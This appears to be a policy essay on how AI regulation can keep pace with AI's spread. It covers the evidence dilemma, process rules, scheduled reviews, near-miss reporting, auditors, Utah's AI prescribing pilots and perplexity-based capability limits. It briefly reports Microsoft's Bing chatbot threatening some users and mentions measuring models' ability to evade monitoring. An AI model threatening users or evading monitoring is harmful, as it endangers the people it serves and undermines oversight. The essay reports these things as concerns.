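Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021) defines the pacing problem as technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. Some activities fall under outdated rules, as AI hiring tools do in the United States, and others are not regulated at all.

The best AI models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow regulation would be a problem even if AI spread no faster than it does now. They say they have seen no rapid adoption of AI in high-consequence tasks, but they want regulators to keep watching for it. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) adds that people quickly come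 to expect better tools, while governments have become less able to adapt.

One objection is that existing laws can cover AI even without an AI-specific law. *The Value of Waiting*, an essay from the American think tank AEI, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. Officials can also use consumer protection law and order product recalls. This is a useful correction, but the count doesn't show how many of those documents set a limit an inspector could check.

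Another objection is that people haven't agreed on what the rules should be. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) suggests that regulation may lag behind technology simply because of this uncertainty. Only some of the accidents a new technology makes possible ever happen, so regulators need ways to respond to real problems more than they need a complete set of answers in advance. That works well when the first accidents are small, but it is a poor plan for harms so severe that society must avoid even one.

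Rules can also lag behind technology because governments choose not to act sooner. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* argues that the familiar picture of lawmakers always arriving too late hides the leading role governments have played in AI. Two cases lend this view some support. Congress was slow to act on the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments, but in 2026 the American government restricted Anthropic's models without waiting for a new law. Governments can evidently act quickly when they want to, though writing fair and clear rules takes longer.

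If the cause is unwillingness, slower integration won't solve the problem, as the long wait for factory boiler rules suggests.

### The evidence dilemma

Even a willing government has to decide how much evidence to wait for before acting. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), produced by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". It warns that early measures might prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it too late to reduce a risk.

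The report was soon out of date. Its experts finished writing on December 5, 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. The model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach, so Bengio had to add a note.

AEI compares waiting to a financial option: regulators who wait keep the freedom to act later, when they know more. An invented example shows when this is worth doing. Suppose a rule would cost £10 million, and there is a 40% chance that the danger it addresses is real. If it is real, the rule would prevent £30 million of harm. Acting now has an expected benefit of $0.4 \times 30 - 10$, or £2 million. If regulators wait a year and learn the truth, they avoid paying for a useless rule, but a real danger does $h$ million pounds of harm in the meantime. The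 expected benefit of waiting is then

$$0.4 \times (30 - h - 10)$$

If $h$ is 5, waiting is worth £6 million, three times as much as acting now. If $h$ is 18, waiting is worth only £0.8 million. Waiting is also a mistake if the year produces no evidence. With $h$ at 5, regulators would be just as uncertain but have less harm left to prevent, and the rule's expected benefit would have fallen to $0.4 \times 25 - 10$, or zero.

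The case for waiting depends on somebody producing evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this often won't happen without regulation, because companies can choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. A government that acts only on existing evidence will also neglect harms that are harder to study.

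A clean record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew safely nine times before it exploded during launch in 1986. Those nine flights could rule out with 95% confidence only a failure rate above $1 - 0.05^{1/9}$, or about 28% per flight, by the same reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to self-driving cars.

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling. There is still little direct evidence for some of the most serious AI risks.

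Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a company may do with its AI systems, while process rules govern how it does it, for instance by requiring it to report serious incidents. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. Critics might object that process rules are a burden and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the burden is usually much lighter than that of a ban, and that any stricter rules would be based on what people had learned.

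Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies", although they expect slow change and reject most attempts to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. People who disagree about how fast AI will spread can therefore still agree on collecting evidence now.

### Which uses does slow integration protect?

How much protection slow integration provides depends mainly on whether anyone has both the ability and a reason to delay a use of the technology until there is evidence.

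| Use of AI | Who can delay it | Does slow integration help? |
|---|---|---|
| Products that need official approval | Regulators and buyers | Yes, if somebody other than the seller tests them |
| Office work that people check | Employers and workers | Mostly, while people still check it |
| Hiring, benefits and policing | Employers and agencies, but not the people they judge | Partly |
| Health advice and companionship for consumers | Mainly the company that sells the product | Very little |
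| Research inside AI companies | The companies themselves | Very little |
| Attacks with capable models | Mainly the developer, before release | No, and it may slow the defenders |

The answer is least clear for hiring, benefits and policing. An employer or agency may take years to install a system, which gives standard-setters time to work. But the people it is used on can't opt out, and anyone it wrongly rejects may never find out why. The organization may then see few complaints and conclude that the system works. The extra years help only if someone outside the organization looks for errors.

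The same model can also have several of these uses. A hospital might spend two years testing a model before its doctors rely on it, while its patients use the same model at home to ask about their symptoms. The hospital's testing does not protect those patients, and a standard that covered only hospitals would miss the use that spread first.

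## What could shorten the gap between use and standards?

Regulators and companies could shorten the gap by writing standards faster or by delaying use until there is evidence. Rules for air pollution and aviation have kept up with new evidence fairly well, mainly because someone was responsible for collecting it. Delaying use is practical when a product needs official permission, as with an AI system that began prescribing acne medicine in Utah in October 2026. It is much harder for the most capable models, because the companies that build them haven't agreed on what to measure.

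### Rules about the process

A regulator who doesn't know how to test a product can require its maker to look for dangers, record them and fix them. UL 4600, EN 18286 and the EU's code of practice all take roughly this approach. Experts can write such rules fairly quickly, and the rules stay relevant when the product changes because they don't name a particular test or score.

There is some evidence that requiring companies to plan how to reduce harm works. In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied 14 American state laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals but didn't set them a target. Among about 31,000 factories, those under such laws cut their releases by more than the others did. But the factories reported their own releases, and chemical releases are easier to measure than the harm from a chatbot's advice.

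The main weakness is that a company can keep excellent records of a test that misses the danger, and an inspector who checks only the records will approve them.

### Rules with a date for review

Experts can also publish an imperfect rule and commit to revising it. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American initiatives and found only five in which officials had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and somebody gathered new evidence for the review. Six agencies or programmes had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any had taken place. The car safety agency NHTSA had studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff didn't know of anyone using those studies to change the rules.

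Air pollution regulation is the best example of how scheduled reviews could help. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. It later paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform those reviews. The first particle limit covered all airborne particles because officials were worried about visible smoke. Studies then linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, so the EPA changed the limit to cover particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added one for particles under 2.5 micrometres. Without the reviews, inspectors might have kept measuring all particles together instead of the smaller ones more strongly linked to illness.

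The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, though, and started several reviews only after people sued. McCray and colleagues found that agencies rarely want to reopen a rule, because it costs money and can make them look indecisive. They suspect companies often prefer a stable bad rule to a changing one. In all five successful programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided on the rule.

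This matters for the European AI standards that CEN and CENELEC plan to publish without a final vote, leaving comments for the next version. Promising a next version will achieve little unless somebody pays for the research and has to act on it. Five years would also be far too long for a test of a model that its maker replaces within months.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA regulates medical devices, including AI that reads scans. A company normally has to go back to the agency before it makes a significant change to a device. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve some future changes along with the original product. The company submits a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result each test must produce. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release any change that fits the plan and passes the tests.

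Suppose a program looks for tumours in lung scans. Its maker could get advance approval to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If the maker wanted the program to look for heart disease too, it would have to apply again.

The FDA approved a plan of this kind in 2020 for software that helps nurses take ultrasound images of the heart, so the method is workable. The approval doesn't show that the method keeps patients safe over many updates. The method also requires a good test at the start and a maker who knows what will change. A new version of a general chatbot can have abilities that nobody thought to put in a plan.

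### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes names from the reports before it shares them, and the FAA generally doesn't punish a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

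Incident reports are more useful when someone investigates the serious incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for crashes and some near misses. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer and the government of resisting the board's advice. According to McCray and colleagues, the board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities have carried out more than 80% of them.

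In November 2026, the EU's scientific and ethics advisers recommended incident reporting and learning from near misses for AI in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Reporting would probably work best for trained users, such as nurses and programmers, who can recognise a mistake. A job applicant usually can't tell that a program wrongly rejected them. Reports also don't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many uses went unreported. Pilots who file reports get protection from punishment in return, but a busy nurse may get only more paperwork.

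### Auditors and insurers

Outside auditors can check a company's claims while public standards are still incomplete, but who pays them matters greatly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories cut pollution.

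The same arrangement could work for AI, but even an honest auditor of a hiring program may lack the legal limit and measuring instrument that the Gujarat auditors had.

Insurers have their own money at stake, which is why they wrote wiring rules so early. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines audits with insurance for AI agents, much as Hartford did for boilers. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has only a short record of them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A fault in a widely used model could also bring claims from thousands of customers at once, which insurers would struggle to cover.

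### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has an office that can suspend a state rule for one company while officials study its product. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that companies shouldn't have to wait "years and years for the government to figure itself out".

In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne medicine there without a doctor's appointment. The patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone. The system can prescribe only a few creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. It has to refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

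| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or referral |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the doctors, written approval from the state and no serious injuries. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a serious injury at any stage puts doctors back in charge of every prescription. Nolla must buy insurance that covers AI errors or insure itself, and its agreement with the state bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm.

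A hundred cases are enough for a rough check of how often doctors agree with the system. If the long-run agreement rate is 90%, the system has about a 6% chance of reaching at least 95 agreements in 100 cases. If the rate is 97%, the chance is about 92%.

Rare injuries are another matter. By the rule of three that Kalra and Paddock's method gives for test driving, 500 patients without a serious injury show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about

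$$\frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%$$

or one in 167. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the pilot would have a 95% chance of seeing no injuries at all.

Doctors already know the side effects of these creams from decades of use. The pilot mainly has to show that the AI gives them to the right people, and most mistakes are easy to reverse because the patient can stop using the cream. The same 500 cases would be far too few for a new drug or one that can be fatal.

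The third stage is better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose the system writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and a software update makes ten of them wrong. Each wrong prescription has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that doctors see at least one that month is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. They would then have to recognise it as a new fault rather than an isolated mistake.

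Agreement with doctors is also only a proxy for patient outcomes, and the agreement rate depends on how officials count it. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two agreed with 97% of the recommendations, so the system would pass a 95% test only if officials counted agreement by either doctor.

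Utah has already revised that pilot. Doctronic could originally apply for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, most of which might have been for a few common drugs, but now it needs 250 in each group of medicines. The state also removed flecainide, one of the two heart drugs that raised the death rate in the 1980s trial, from the list of drugs the system could renew. So a staged release can lead to better rules within months. But the state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. The board and the AI office now have a joint working group, which would have been more useful before the pilot began.

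### Limits on the most capable models

Staged release does little about harm from research inside AI companies or from the first few people who misuse a model. An agreed limit on AI's abilities might reduce these harms. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued that companies should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit as they become more confident in their safeguards.

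Such a limit needs a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The text has $N$ pieces, each a word or part of one, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to piece $i$ before seeing it. $L$ is called the loss. If the model always gives the right piece a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress.

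Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared limits but gave three objections to basing them on loss. The first is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and developers reward good results. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how much this matters:

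| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can shift a model's loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Another, practical problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so their loss levels aren't comparable, though their trends are. A common limit would require testing every model on the same text, which none of them had seen in training.

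A limit on loss might still give standards more time to catch up. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that also held for the leading companies, then during the 41 months it took to produce Europe's first AI standard, models would improve as much as they normally do in about 21 months. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over so directly, since companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

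Kaplan would rather combine measures of general ability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is harder to game but also harder to agree on. Under Pachocki's plan, a company could pass a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Somebody would have to write a test for that too, so the plan makes progress depend on a safety standard that doesn't exist yet. The plan is also voluntary, and a company that ignored it could overtake those that complied.

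### What these methods would cost

Waiting to use AI delays its benefits as well as its harms. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Taken literally, those figures imply that this difficulty causes more than 3,000 deaths a month. Pavelle is selling a solution, though, and part of the difficulty is the price of drugs, which AI prescription renewals don't change. Still, even a small fraction of those deaths would be a strong reason not to make every use of AI wait equally long. The EU's advisers suggest letting low-risk uses move faster and requiring stronger testing for those that are high-risk or hard to reverse.

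Setting a standard early can also lock in a poor method. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new AI laws assumed companies would improve models by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. A limit on perplexity would repeat the mistake, since perplexity measures only pretraining. The EPA's first particle limit also used a poor measure, but the law required officials to keep reconsidering the limit.

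Even in a careful trial like Utah's, doctors' reviews can become box-ticking. A doctor who has agreed with the system's last fifty prescriptions may barely read the next one, and the agreement rate would then rise without the system getting any better. Airport screeners can also stop paying attention, so some X-ray machines occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon to test whether the screener notices. Utah could similarly add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions during the first stage, when no patient would receive them.

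Small companies also find these requirements harder to meet. At Nolla's lowest price of $4.99 a month, its first hundred patients would bring in about $500 a month. If each of the two doctors spends five minutes on every patient's prescription, they will need nearly 17 hours in total. The company also needs malpractice insurance, audits and several rounds of revisions to the proposal. A large company can spread these costs over millions of later customers. Governments could reduce the disadvantage by paying for shared test data and auditors, which would also make the auditors less dependent on the companies they check.
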